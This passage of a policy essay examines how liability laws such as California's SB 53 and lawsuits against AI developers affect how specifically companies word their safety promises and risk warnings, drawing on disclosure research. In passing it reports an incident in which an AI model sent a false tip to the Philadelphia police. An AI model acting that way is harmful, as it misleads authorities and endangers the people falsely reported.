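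Laws that penalize companies for breaking their own commitments can also encourage them to promise less, and in vaguer terms. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. A developer that promised to delay a release and didn't would obviously be in breach, but if it had promised "appropriate action", its lawyers could argue for years about what "appropriate" means.

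Pao and colleagues followed the same logic in June 2026 when they recommended plain, nontechnical language to companies as the safer course. They point out that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery. Their main example is the Cruise ruling, in which a defined term was riskier than an everyday one. The risk is also growing, with 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025 by a count they cite, more than twice as many as in 2023.

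Plain wording can still be specific. "Our monitor missed 22 of every 100 dangerous prompts in our hardest test" contains no technical term with an outside definition, and anyone can understand it and check it against the records. A company can write sentences like this and still follow much of the lawyers' advice, but it gives up some protection, because a court is less likely to dismiss a number as puffery than a phrase like "robust safeguards".

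### Warnings as evidence against the companies

Candid warnings may also be risky. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and disrupting other people's use of their property, including computer systems. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) adds that the nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly creating the danger.

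Public warnings are useful evidence of what a company knew. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also quote an amended Anthropic investor filing, dated two days before the suit, about harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The nonprofits accept these warnings, writing that the companies "are not wrong".

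Anthropic told investors on 26 October that its statements about AI risk might be used against it in litigation, and 17 days later a complaint used them. A lawyer who read the complaint could reasonably advise every AI executive to stop giving interviews about human extinction.

The suit doesn't depend only on warnings, though. The complaint opens with incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits could have cited these even if the companies had said nothing about the risks. No court has ruled on the nonprofits' arguments, so it is too early to say whether the warnings will hurt the companies.

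The complaint also shows why a warning needs a date and a scope. The nonprofits cite Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and say he includes a large-scale biological attack in this threat. The estimate comes from 2025, but their source for the attack is a news report from July 2023. It would be harder to combine two warnings in this way if each specified its outcome and period in one sentence.

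### Evidence from company reporting

Most research on whether liability makes companies say less is about financial reporting. In 1995, Congress gave American companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts if they added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts afterwards. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had kept some of them from sharing forecasts.

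Lawsuits themselves seem to have the same effect. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 cases in which shareholders had sued over a company's disclosures. After being sued, the companies gave investors less information.

The evidence on warnings is more encouraging. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the risk warnings in companies' annual reports. While these were voluntary, companies in greater danger of being sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. When the regulator made the warnings compulsory, the other companies improved and the gap narrowed.

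One explanation for these results is that companies write what the law rewards. A good warning helped protect a forecast, so the most exposed companies took more care with their warnings. Lawmakers could apply this to AI by protecting a safety claim only if the developer published the claim's evidence and limits alongside it. California's good-faith exception doesn't require this, but publishing evidence would make it easier for a developer to show that its claim was reasonable.

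The environmental evidence is weaker. In 2022, the climate consultancy South Pole found that roughly a quarter of the surveyed companies with climate targets didn't plan to publicise them. Fear of greenwashing accusations is a plausible reason, but this kind of survey can't separate it from others. The financial studies may not apply well to AI, because investors can check a profit forecast within months, while a claim about catastrophic risk may go untested for years.

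### Making specific wording worth the risk

California's good-faith exception gives honest mistakes some protection, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as a limit on the ban on misleading statements. Failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation that the exception doesn't cover. A developer therefore has more protection when an honest claim turns out to be wrong than when a specific promise turns out to be too hard to keep. The exception doesn't help against the nonprofits either, because they quote the warnings as true.

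Promises work better with end dates. "Until 30 June 2027, we will run these 60 tasks on every new model" commits a company to a precise test without tying it to that test forever, and readers know when to look for a replacement. Similarly, the experts who led the work on the EU Code recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company could still let an unwelcome promise lapse quietly, so the promise should include a duty to replace it or explain why not.

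METR's template shows another way to write a clear rule that allows for changes in the science. It names three models that their developers treated in 2025 as possibly able to help non-experts make biological weapons. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on the relevant tests has reached the same tier, "unless future evidence" indicates otherwise, and gives a laboratory study as an example of such evidence.

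Required content makes vagueness less rewarding, because a company can't avoid a difficult question by leaving it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for setting no standard for how good a company's commitments must be, and for not requiring a company to reduce even a catastrophic risk it has found. It also thinks the law can't adapt as the technology changes. That last criticism is a little harsh, because a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although lawmakers would still have to adopt them.

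The EU has gone further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the AI Act is fairly vague about how developers should "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and that the Code is meant to fill in the detail. But signatories still base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they themselves consider its risks acceptable, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute (2025) uses to compare company frameworks. A company could answer every required question and still set itself a low standard, but readers would at least be able to see that standard.

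Readers can also discourage vagueness. A bank's procurement team could give "we take appropriate measures" the same score as a blank answer, and tell suppliers in advance that it will. A journalist could print the disputed sentence in full, which would embarrass the organization that wrote it if the sentence is evasive. Ordinary consumers are less likely to apply this pressure, judging by the traffic-light experiment, in which people treated a missing label about the same as a yellow one.

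The pressure works only if a supplier gains more by publishing an honest bad result than by staying silent. If a bank turns down a supplier that published a 22% miss rate and buys from one that published nothing, both suppliers will have a reason to publish nothing next time.
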